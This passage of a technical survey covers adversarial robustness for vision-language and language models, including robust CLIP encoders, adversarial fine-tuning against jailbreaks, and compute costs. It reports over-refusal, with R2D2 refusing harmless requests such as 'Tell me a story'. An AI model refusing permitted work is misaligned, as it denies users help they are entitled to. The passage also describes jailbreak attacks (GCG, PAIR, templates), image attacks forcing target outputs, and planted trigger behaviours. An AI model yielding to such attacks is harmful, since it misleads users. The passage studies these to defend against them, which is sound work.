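LLaVA and similar models get their view of a picture from a frozen CLIP encoder, so a user can replace that encoder without retraining the rest. Schlarmann and colleagues did this and averaged LLaVA's scores on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. The original encoder scored 76.2 on clean pictures and 1.0 under attack at 4/255. FARE scored 65.0 and 26.3, and TeCoA scored 55.2 and 24.0, with both encoders trained at 4/255. (In the tests by Malik and colleagues described earlier, AdvXL's encoder resisted attacks on LLaVA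 much better than FARE's, but it had needed adversarial training on web-scale data.)

Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. They used six target sentences, 25 pictures for each, and 10,000 attack steps. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded all 150 times, even at 2/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it never succeeded at either radius. An attack with only 500 steps was much less successful, even against the original encoder.

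Robust encoders give only partial protection against pictures designed to make LLaVA answer harmful requests. With perturbations of up to 16/255, such pictures worked for 24 of 40 requests with the original encoder and 15 with FARE. But LLaVA with FARE answered 13 of the 40 even without an attack, and 23 at 64/255. A robust image encoder also doesn't protect against attacks through the text.

### Captions, later methods and their costs

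Waseda and colleagues add captions to FARE's loss. Their method, QT-AFT, attacks each training picture so that its embedding moves away from both the original embedding and that of a detailed caption, then trains the encoder to undo both changes. They compared the methods on a CLIP ViT-B/16 with perturbations of up to 4/255 and averaged the results over 16 unseen datasets.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
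|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| QT-AFT with class labels instead of captions | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| QT-AFT with captions | 51.6% | 25.8% |

Captions therefore added 2.5 points of robust accuracy over labels. On the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT averaged 24.7% and FARE 25.5%, but PCAM distorts this comparison too. Without PCAM, QT-AFT averaged 24.3% and FARE 23.5%, so captions appear to help the larger network less.

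Fine-tuning the ViT-L/14 took about six days on four A100s, or 576 A100-hours, compared with 10 for the ViT-B/16. The larger network needs only about five times as much computation per picture, so most of this 58-fold difference probably comes from less efficient use of the hardware. It would be worth timing a few steps before committing to the larger network. Both networks can use the same captions, so the 480 A100-hours of caption writing are needed only once. FARE needs no captions and should take about as long to train, because it uses the same number of epochs and attack steps.

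Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that labels are the wrong target for fine-tuning because they pull many different pictures towards one text. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes on a million captioned pictures from the web with CLIP's own contrastive loss, keeping the text encoder frozen. They report better results than earlier methods on 14 datasets, and that results improve steadily with more pictures. Penalizing changes in the embeddings helped clean accuracy, while penalizing changes in the similarity scores helped robustness.

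The ranking of these newer methods isn't settled. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight of them after fine-tuning on CC3M, another collection of captioned web pictures. FARE had higher clean accuracy than AdvFLYP in 9 of 11 results. The paper's own method, TRAG, was best or joint best in 9.

### A robust filter in front of a frozen model

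A user who can't change the encoder at all can put a small trained network in front of it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, propose CRoPD, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it:

1. Train the autoencoder on pictures from the new task, without labels. One part of the loss measures how well it reconstructs clean pictures. The other is an adversarial contrastive loss, which pulls the compressed versions of a clean picture and its attacked copy together and pushes those of other pictures away.
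2. Pass the task's labelled pictures through the autoencoder and the frozen model, and train a new last layer on the output.

The attack steps run only through the autoencoder's first half, so they take little compute even if the frozen model is huge. But the autoencoder learns from the task's images, so a new task may need a small additional round of adversarial training.

Training the autoencoder only to repair attacked pictures isn't enough. Liu and colleagues construct a case where the reconstruction is almost perfect but the classifier that uses it still fails, because the classifier is sensitive to the tiny remaining error.

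They also prove that an attack can raise the classification loss by at most $M_C$ times the distance between the compressed versions of the clean and attacked pictures. $M_C$ measures how quickly the loss can change as the compressed version changes. If the two versions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.98, their distance is $\sqrt{2-2\times0.98}=0.2$. The bound on the rise in loss is then 1 if $M_C=5$, which is a useful guarantee, but 10 if $M_C=50$, which is too loose to offer any protection.

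In CRoPD, $M_C$ has to account for the decoder and the frozen model as well as the last layer. Ordinary networks are very sensitive to small changes in their input, so the true value of $M_C$ could be large and the guarantee very weak. A convincing test of such a filter would attack the autoencoder and the frozen model together, using gradients through both.

### Robust in-context learning

A transformer can also adapt to a task without changing its weights, through in-context learning. The user puts labelled examples, called demonstrations, into the input with the new question. Kumano (2026) proved in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that one adversarially pretrained transformer can be robust on new tasks in this way, even though the demonstrations are clean.

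The proof covers a simple family of tasks with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$$

The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ are the same in every task. Only $U$, a random rotation or reflection, differs, and the transformer has to infer it from the demonstrations. The attacker may change the question, but not the demonstrations, by up to $\epsilon\sqrt d$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. The theorem assumes that

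- $\mu$ isn't zero, and the data vary in every direction
- the attack radius is smaller than the length of $\mu$, so the attacker can't erase the difference between the classes
- the transformer uses linear attention, which leaves out the usual softmax step, and has at least $r$ layers, where $r$ is the number of distinct variances among the directions that help to separate the classes

Under these assumptions, there are weights for which the robust error on every task in the family exceeds the lowest possible robust error by at most a constant divided by $N$, the number of demonstrations. Kumano also shows that adversarial pretraining on enough tasks leads to such weights if an additional assumption about the loss function holds, while ordinary pretraining doesn't, even with unlimited data.

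An example with two input numbers shows why ordinary pretraining fails. Suppose the first number has mean 2 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The best ordinary classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 2 and 20. The best robust classifier uses the same formula but first adds a constant $\tau$ to each variance. For an attack radius of about 1.02, $\tau$ is 1 and the weights are about 1 and 0.2.

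| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary | 2 and 20 | 99.8% | almost 0% |
| Best robust | 1 and 0.2 | 97.9% | 84.1% |

The ordinary classifier relies equally on both numbers, since each adds 4 to its average score. But the second number is so faint that an attacker can easily reverse it, and its large weight magnifies the change. Clean demonstrations contain no information about the attack radius, so the transformer can only learn how much to discount faint signals during pretraining. The two variances differ, so $r$ is 2 and the transformer needs at least two layers.

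The unseen tasks are all rotated or reflected versions of the same problem, so they vary much less than the datasets used to test CLIP. Even on these similar tasks, robust prediction needs more demonstrations than ordinary prediction to get equally close to the best possible error, much as robust training needed more examples in the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues.

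## Adversarial fine-tuning of language models

A robust image encoder can't stop attacks that come through text. Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attack on a chatbot usually rewords a request or adds text to it so that the model complies when it would otherwise refuse. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model on such inputs. This can make the model less useful on harmless requests, much as adversarial training can lower an image classifier's accuracy on clean images.

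### Why robustness comes after pretraining

Developers normally add robustness after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A model that has only been pretrained hasn't learned to refuse any requests, so there are no refusals to make robust.

Attacking every pretraining text would also take far too much compute. Pretraining the largest model in Pythia, a family of open research models, took about $2\times10^{22}$ operations. By the accounting used for images, a ten-step attack on every batch would multiply this by 7.7, and a search over actual text by several hundred.

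Attacks on text need more compute than attacks on images because an attacker can change a pixel value gradually but can only replace a token with a different one. Adding ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{47}$ combinations. A standard search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then runs the model on many of them to find the best one. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, put the compute for one GCG step at about 131 forward passes, compared with 2 for a PGD step on an image.

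### Size alone is an unreliable defence

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested ten Pythia models and several sizes of Qwen2.5, a more capable family from Alibaba. They turned the models into classifiers by replacing the last layer, which left the Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Each classifier trained for three epochs on 20,000 examples of one of these tasks:

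- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
- Helpful and Harmless (two tasks): in which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful, or less harmful?
- PasswordMatch: are these two passwords the same?
- WordLength: which of these two words is longer?

Classification makes it clear when an attack has succeeded, and even the smallest model did well on most of the tasks before any attack. The researchers also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

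Larger classifiers were sometimes more robust. On IMDB, GCG attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on WordLength. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam.

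The chat models did become steadily more robust with size. Unlike the classifiers, they had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from each example in that training.

### The training loop

Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained the classifiers in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training texts using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
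2. Draw 1,000 texts from the pool and the clean training set. Attacked texts make up 20% of the first round and 80% from the fourth round on. Later rounds favour recent attacks and those with a high loss.
3. Train on these 1,000 texts, save the weights, and begin the next round.

The attack increases from 8 to 64 GCG steps during the run, because a weak attack soon stops finding mistakes. The smallest model trains for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which keeps total compute roughly similar.

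Image classifiers normally train on fresh adversarial examples at every step, but here training can reuse examples from a pool. Searching for these examples still takes nearly all the compute. In the last round, attacking 200 texts for 64 steps takes up to 1.7 million forward passes by Ehghaghi and colleagues' count, while training on 1,000 texts takes about 3,000.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved.

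Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack that doesn't use gradients. When the added tokens came near the end of the text instead of at the very end, larger models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning.

### Fewer examples but more compute

Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer rounds of training but more compute to reach a given robustness. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their published data to measure how fast the number of rounds and the compute change with model size. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% on Spam under a 128-step GCG attack, with clean accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. All eight Pythia models in the data, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, reached this target.

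For a model with $N$ parameters, the compute needed grew as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The number of training examples fell as $N^{-0.42}$. These results agree because the compute for each example grows roughly in proportion to $N$:

$$\text{compute}=\text{examples}\times\text{compute per example}\;\propto\;N^{-0.42}\times N=N^{0.58}$$

This is almost the same as the separately fitted exponent of 0.60. All the Pythia models were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute is proportional to $N$. Adversarial training compute, as a fraction of pretraining compute, therefore falls as $N^{-0.40}$.

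| Quantity | Grows as | Change from the smallest to the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and pretraining compute | $N$ | 340 times as much |
| Adversarial training examples | $N^{-0.42}$ | about a twelfth as many |
| Adversarial training compute | $N^{0.60}$ | about 33 times as much |
| Share of pretraining compute | $N^{-0.40}$ | from about 0.3% to 0.03% |

A developer with a fixed number of GPU-hours will thus find a larger model harder to make robust, while one who can already afford to pretrain it will find the added cost relatively smaller. (The scaling laws for CIFAR-10 describe the best use of a fixed budget, not the compute needed for a fixed target, so their exponents aren't comparable with these.)

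The exponent is less certain than its interval suggests, because the training recipe changed with model size. Canale notes that the small models trained for more rounds against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated their compute and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but the interval from those models alone is −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be conclusive.

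The exponents for the other tasks ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. When the training attack used random tokens instead of GCG, no model reached the target, so the result depends on the training attack as well as on model size.

### Attacker and defender spending

Attack success rises smoothly with the compute the attacker spends. Howe and colleagues describe this with a straight line on logarithmic scales, which is equivalent to

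$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=c\,\kappa^{a}$$

where $\rho$ is the attack success rate, $\kappa$ is the attacker's compute, and $c$ and $a$ are constants fitted for each model. If $a$ were 1, for example, ten times the compute would raise a success rate of 1% to about 9%. A low success rate therefore means little unless the attacker's budget is also known.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) adversarially trained a model that searches for relevant passages. A limited attack fooled it 9% of the time, but an attack that searched longer and more widely fooled it 78% of the time.

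To compare attackers with defenders, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender spends more on adversarial training. If the defender spends $D$, the attacker needs an amount $A$ that grows roughly as

$$A\propto D^{s}$$

The exponent $s$ was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could keep up while increasing compute more slowly than the defender. If $s$ were 0.5 and the defender used four times as much compute, the attacker would need only twice as much. The exponent was even lower for attacks that placed the tokens in unexpected positions.

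This compares growth rates, not total compute. $D$ is the compute for the whole adversarial training run, while $A$ is the compute to attack a single text. A defender trains once for all users, but an attacker may need only one successful attack.

Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually take more compute than defence if this continues. That is an extrapolation from small classifiers, and it assumes that attack methods don't improve.

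### Size in Qwen chat models and reward models

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model with harmful requests from a standard test set. Their gradient attack was GCG, and their template attack put each request into one of several ready-made prompts. Compute figures are in trillions of operations.

| Parameters | Gradient attack, compute for 50% success | Gradient attack, success after ten tries | Template attack, compute for 50% success | Template attack, success after ten tries |
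|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The gradient attack needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, mostly because each attack step takes about 15 times as much compute on the larger model. The largest model was nearly as vulnerable to templates as the smallest. An attacker will usually choose the method that takes less compute, so size gave these models little practical protection.

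Larger reward models weren't consistently more robust either. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and an attack succeeds if edits to a worse answer raise its score above that of a better one. Tamber and colleagues tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, which as far as they know had no adversarial training. Gradient-guided token swaps succeeded 86% of the time against the model with 1 billion parameters, 68% against the one with 3 billion and 88% against the one with 8 billion. The models started from different versions of Llama, Meta's open model family, so size may not explain all of the difference.

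### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Before any other computation, a language model turns each token into an embedding. Its numbers can change gradually, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to avoid searching over words during training. Their first method, CAT, minimises the average of

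$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

- $f_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer under the current weights $\theta$.
- $x$ is a harmful request in embedded form, and $\delta$ is a small change to its embeddings that makes the harmful answer more likely.
- $y$ is a refusal and $\hat y$ is the harmful answer. The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
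- $x_u$ and $y_u$ are a harmless request and its answer, included to keep the model useful.

Each token's embedding can change by at most 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. The second method, CAPO, discourages the model from moving too far from its original answers instead of using harmless conversations.

They compared both methods with R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks. In the table, a pass is one forward or one backward pass, and the times are for Mistral-7B on one A100.

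| Method | Passes per adversarial example | Passes in the whole run | Time per weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,570 | 166 million | 1,568 seconds |
| CAT | 20 | 0.23 million | 3.2 seconds |
| CAPO | 20 | 0.55 million | 3.2 seconds |

The often-quoted 299-fold saving matches the totals for CAPO. The saving per adversarial example is about 128-fold, and the rest comes from a shorter run. At these speeds, CAPO's 360 updates would take about 19 minutes and CAT's 780 about 42 minutes. Finding good settings adds much more time, since all the experiments together used at least 1,904 GPU-hours.

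Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, using LoRA to save memory. The models' robustness to changed embeddings mostly carried over to attacks that used real text. PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, succeeded 10% of the time against a model trained with CAT and 40% against R2D2, but it often succeeded against two other models trained with CAT.

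No attack succeeded against Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, after CAPO training. But the test used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate could still be about 7%.

The same fine-tuning without the attack gave no extra robustness. A single attack step gave about as much robustness as ten but reduced usefulness slightly more. If compute is counted as it was for images, using one step instead of ten would cut the compute for an update from about 23 forward passes to 5.

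Training on embeddings improved robustness less in reward models than in chatbots. When Tamber and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model with a one-step embedding attack, the success rate of gradient-guided token swaps fell only from 95% to 93%. Training on four kinds of attack together reduced it to 65%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but swaps to plausible words still succeeded 97% of the time. The experiments used a very large search budget and a different training loss, so the results don't contradict those for chatbots, but they suggest including several kinds of attack in training.

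*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang and Birrell, 2026) builds on CAT and CAPO by giving harder examples more weight. In the simplest version of this idea, the weights grow exponentially with the loss, so two examples with losses of 1 and 3 would get about 12% and 88% of the weight.

### Perturbing the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations passed between a network's layers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for failures that developers can't yet trigger with any known input. Later layers represent more abstract information, so a small change there may produce a failure that would be hard to trigger by changing the input. Casper and colleagues used the method to remove trojans, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger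 sets off, and to defend against types of attack left out of training.

Ordinary safety training can miss behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. In a separate experiment, Canale planted such a behaviour in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Fine-tuning removed it within 256 examples when the defender knew the trigger, but it survived at four of the five sizes when the defender didn't. Canale didn't test latent adversarial training, which is meant for unknown triggers.

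The method can also save compute, because attack steps only need to run through the layers after the perturbation. If the perturbation is halfway through the network, a ten-step attack takes about half as much compute, and a full training update takes roughly 40% less. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to reduce compute further by updating only low-rank corrections to the weights.

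Casper and colleagues' original attack is designed only to raise the training loss. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later, targeted version that steers the activations towards particular harmful behaviours. This version is closer to CAT, which also targets a specific harmful answer.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can seem robust because it refuses almost everything. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered harmful requests when they were phrased politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse commands.

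Common tests of usefulness missed R2D2's refusals of harmless requests because, unlike the safety tests, they left out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. R2D2 therefore looked useful without the template and robust with it, but real users only get the chat format. CAT and CAPO refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2, but their models also sometimes refused a request phrased as a command and accepted it when phrased politely.

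The remedy is to test robustness and usefulness in the same format, with harmless requests worded like the harmful ones. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 such requests and checked the answers by hand, which almost anyone fine-tuning a chatbot could do.

The trade-off also depends on the settings. Larger embedding perturbations made CAPO models more robust but less useful, and at the extreme a model was robust but useless.

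According to *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even if it hasn't learned to correct itself once a harmful answer has begun. CAT and CAPO may have this weakness, since every safe answer in their training data is the same short refusal.

### Adversarial safety training in released models

Howe and colleagues call adversarial training an industry-standard approach, but think leading developers probably combine it with other defences, such as separate models that check inputs and outputs. These filters make it hard to tell how much of a commercial chatbot's robustness comes from fine-tuning. Open models are easier to study because anyone can attack them directly.

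Ehghaghi and colleagues tested SafeRL, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B that its developers had trained with reinforcement learning on adversarial requests in natural language. They also tested Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, after each stage of its training. The table gives attack success rates after ten tries.

| Model | Gradient attack (GCG) | Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | Prompt templates |
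|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 after preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, final version | 54% | 79% | 90% |

SafeRL's extra training helped against rewritten requests, which resemble its training data, but made the model more vulnerable to GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural strings of tokens that GCG produces. Protection also varied by topic. With templates, an attacker needed about five times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate for some kinds of harmful request as for others.

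Tulu 3 was most robust after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned from example answers. It then lost much of that robustness in two later stages, which trained it on preferences between answers and on tasks with checkable results. Its developers had also reported a decline in safety during these stages. As with image encoders, later training can undo earlier robustness, so a developer should test the final version of the model as well as the version produced by safety training.

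## Choosing between training from scratch and fine-tuning

Language models usually become robust through fine-tuning, but adversarial training of an image classifier can start from random weights, a normally trained network, or a network that is already robust. Several experiments compare these starting points directly, though none holds everything else equal.

### Robust weights against random weights

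In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a WRN-28-10 on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned it for five epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The table compares the fine-tuned models with models adversarially trained from random weights, under a 20-step attack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Clean, random start | Robust, random start | Clean, robust start | Robust, robust start |
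|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 87.1% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

The robust starting network came from an additional training run with over a million extra pictures. The CIFAR-10 baseline was also weak. It classified all its training pictures correctly under attack, a sign of robust overfitting, and its two accuracies are identical to those of Mądry and colleagues' slightly deeper network, so they may have been taken from that network. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues later reached 56.8% on CIFAR-10 and 28.1% on CIFAR-100 in a somewhat different setup. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from avoiding overfitting, while the gain on CIFAR-100 is more convincing.

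The pretraining had to be adversarial. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ordinary pretraining gave little robustness, as did pretraining against attacks that aim for a particular wrong class. But the pretraining data didn't need to include the same objects as CIFAR-10, since removing the 153 related ImageNet classes lowered a smaller network's score by only about 1 point.

### Ordinary weights against random weights

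The best-matched comparison comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained each network on ImageNet for 50 epochs with a two-step attack, starting from either random weights or ordinary ImageNet weights. Both starting points used the same architecture, adversarial training and dataset. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. A convolutional stem uses a few small convolutions in place of the layer that cuts a picture into patches.

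| Network | Clean, random start | Clean, ordinary start | Robust, random start | Robust, ordinary start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0% | 69.4% | 37.1% | 41.6% |
| ViT-S | 61.5% | 66.8% | 31.8% | 39.1% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 62.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 44.3% |

Starting from ordinary pretrained weights also made heavy data augmentation possible, which added another 4.9 points for the ConvNeXt-T. Training ConvNeXt from random weights with the same augmentation failed. Weights pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K gave no further benefit.

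The comparison leaves out the computation for ordinary training. If that took 300 epochs, a common length, it needed 900 forward passes per picture, against 350 for the adversarial phase. The combined 1,250 passes would be enough for nearly 180 adversarial epochs from random weights, but nobody ran that experiment. Weights from ordinary training are therefore clearly the better starting point for someone who can download them, but may not be for someone who has to train them first.

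A smaller test in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) found almost no difference between training from scratch and fine-tuning. Networks were trained with TRADES on STL-10, either from scratch or from an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 without labels. Those trained from scratch reached 66.7% clean accuracy and 66.5% accuracy under attack, while those trained from the encoder reached 67.4% on both.

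The attack evidently did almost nothing, so these figures are weak evidence about robustness. The attacker made one fixed perturbation using the public encoder, not the finished classifier, and added it to every picture. An epoch took 49 seconds when training from scratch and 61 when starting from the encoder, but these times don't show which approach needs less training in total.

The learning rate may explain why the encoder helped so little. In the first stage of Zhou and colleagues' own method, lowering the encoder's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised clean accuracy from 24.5% to 77.8%. If fine-tuning a pretrained network brings no benefit, a much lower rate for the pretrained layers than for the new last layer is worth trying.

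### Ordinary weights against robust weights

Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust versions of their architectures, using the same attack and number of epochs as for the ordinary ones. The table shows robust accuracy under ten-step APGD at 4/255. The ordinary networks were fine-tuned with a gradually increasing radius, which suits them better, and the robust ones with a fixed radius.

| Network | Aircraft, ordinary start | Aircraft, robust start | Cars, ordinary start | Cars, robust start |
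|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.1% | 41.8% | 19.3% | 45.8% |
| ViT-B | 13.2% | 43.3% | 19.1% | 49.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 38.0% | 62.0% | 57.7% | 68.4% |

Starting from a robust network worked better every time, but that network had also taken more computation to train. An ordinary network pretrained on much more data can sometimes do better. A ConvNeXt from CLIP reached 74.1% on cars, higher than all the robust networks, but only 50.7% on aircraft.

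Extra pretraining data may also explain why the best ordinary networks overtook the robust ones after 50 epochs in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. The top-ranked network was pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, while all the robust ones used only the usual subset. The ranking also gives less weight to performance against the attack used in training than a test of robust accuracy alone would.

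### A short fine-tuning against full adversarial pretraining

Wang and colleagues compared ΔCLIP, which they trained adversarially from the start, with CLIP encoders that were adversarially fine-tuned for only two epochs. The table gives zero-shot accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Dataset | FARE | TeCoA | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 35.4% | 42.5% | 60.0% |
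| CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 29.7% | 68.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 12.7% | 8.5% | 88.0% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 2.4% | 2.0% | 30.4% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 11.1% | 6.5% | 5.0% |

This comparison holds very little constant. ΔCLIP is a larger network that takes larger images, and its adversarial training used about 5.8 billion samples, over 2,000 times as many as the fine-tuning. The gap shows how much robustness a short fine-tuning can miss, but starting from random weights may have contributed nothing to it.

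### When a shared robust model pays for itself

Suppose that making a shared robust model costs $P$, adapting it to a task costs $f$, and training one task from scratch costs $s$. For $n$ tasks, the shared model is cheaper when

$$P+nf<ns,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>\frac{P}{s-f}$$

This assumes that $f$ is smaller than $s$. Otherwise the shared model never pays for itself.

The ConvNeXt-T of Singh and colleagues provides figures for $P$ and $f$. With $K$ attack steps, each training sample takes $2K+3$ forward passes, so the shared model needed the following for each ImageNet picture:

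- 300 passes for 100 epochs of ordinary training, after adding the convolutional stem to downloaded weights
- 2,100 passes for 300 epochs of adversarial training at 4/255 with two steps
- 175 passes for 25 more epochs at 8/255

That is 2,575 passes for each of 1.28 million pictures, or about 3.3 billion in total. Adapting the network to CIFAR-10 took 20 epochs of ten-step training, or 23 million passes. Ten-step training from scratch for the 200 epochs that Rice and colleagues used takes 230 million passes, which is the value of $s$. The break-even point is $3{,}300/(230-23)$, with passes counted in millions, or about 16 tasks of that size.

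These passes are roughly comparable in computation. Singh and colleagues removed some of the network's downsampling for CIFAR-10, so a small image takes about as much computation as a full-size one, and about as much as it would in a WRN-28-10.

The answer depends heavily on what the user would otherwise do:

| Training from scratch | Adapting the shared model | $s$ (million passes) | $f$ (million passes) | Tasks needed |
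|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 epochs, ten steps | 20 epochs, ten steps | 230 | 23 | 16 |
| 100 epochs, ten steps | 20 epochs, ten steps | 115 | 23 | 36 |
| 100 epochs, one step | 20 epochs, one step | 25 | 5 | 165 |

Smaller datasets also raise the number of tasks needed. With 5,000 pictures per task instead of 50,000, $s$ and $f$ both shrink tenfold, so the case in the first row would need about 160 tasks. But the rule doesn't account for robustness, and a network trained from scratch on 5,000 pictures would probably be much less robust.

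If a user can download the shared model, $P$ is zero and adaptation saves computation starting with the first task. Kumano points out that a developer could recover the initial cost by licensing the model. The user's $P$ would then be the licence fee.

The rule also applies to an encoder that needs no adaptation. Making a CLIP ViT-B/16 robust takes about 10 A100-hours. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, needed an average of 11.4 A100-hours to adapt a robust ViT-B to CIFAR-10 with seven attack steps, and 2.8 with one. If its lower robust accuracy is acceptable, a shared CLIP encoder therefore saves compute from the first such task, or from the fourth if the alternative is single-step adaptation.

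### One small image task

The first thing to try is adversarially fine-tuning a downloaded robust ImageNet network with a single attack step. Zhao and Bagchi did this with a Swin-B on Oxford Flowers, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. It took 10 minutes on one A100, compared with 41 minutes for seven steps. When they updated all the weights, AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 was 43.7% with one step and 43.1% with seven.

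Training from scratch with plain FGSM often collapses at a radius of 8/255. In their fine-tuning runs, plain FGSM never collapsed at 4/255 or 8/255, but it did at 16/255 when they updated all the weights, so a larger radius still requires more attack steps.

Full fine-tuning and training only the last layer are both worth trying. On Stanford Dogs at 4/255, full fine-tuning with one step reached 41.3% under PGD-10 and last-layer training reached 69.0%, probably because ImageNet already contains many dog breeds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, full fine-tuning reached 57.6% and last-layer training 32.5%.

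*A Guide to Robust Generalization* recommends last-layer training as a low-compute way to rank networks before full fine-tuning, but it saves little time per network. With seven steps on Caltech256, Zhao and Bagchi measured 12.0 hours for training the last layer and 13.5 hours for the whole network.

Running AutoAttack on held-out images and some training images, at the radius the application needs, helps decide what to try next. If accuracy is low on both, the network is underfitting, and the next thing to try is a longer run with seven attack steps, which takes about four times as much computation per epoch. If accuracy is low only on the held-out images, the next thing to try is more data, real or generated.

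With generated data, training from scratch can produce a more robust network than fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, Singh and colleagues' fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B has 93.6% clean and 58.2% AutoAttack accuracy, while the WRN-28-10 that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained from scratch with a million images generated by EDM has 91.1% and 63.4%. Fine-tuning is therefore a good first attempt but not necessarily the most robust option, even for a small task. Someone without a suitable generator could first try fine-tuning a CLIP ConvNeXt while gradually increasing the perturbation radius, given its result on cars.

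### Many tasks sharing an encoder

Robust CLIP encoders are already public, so the first thing to try is to download one, such as FARE, and use it unchanged.

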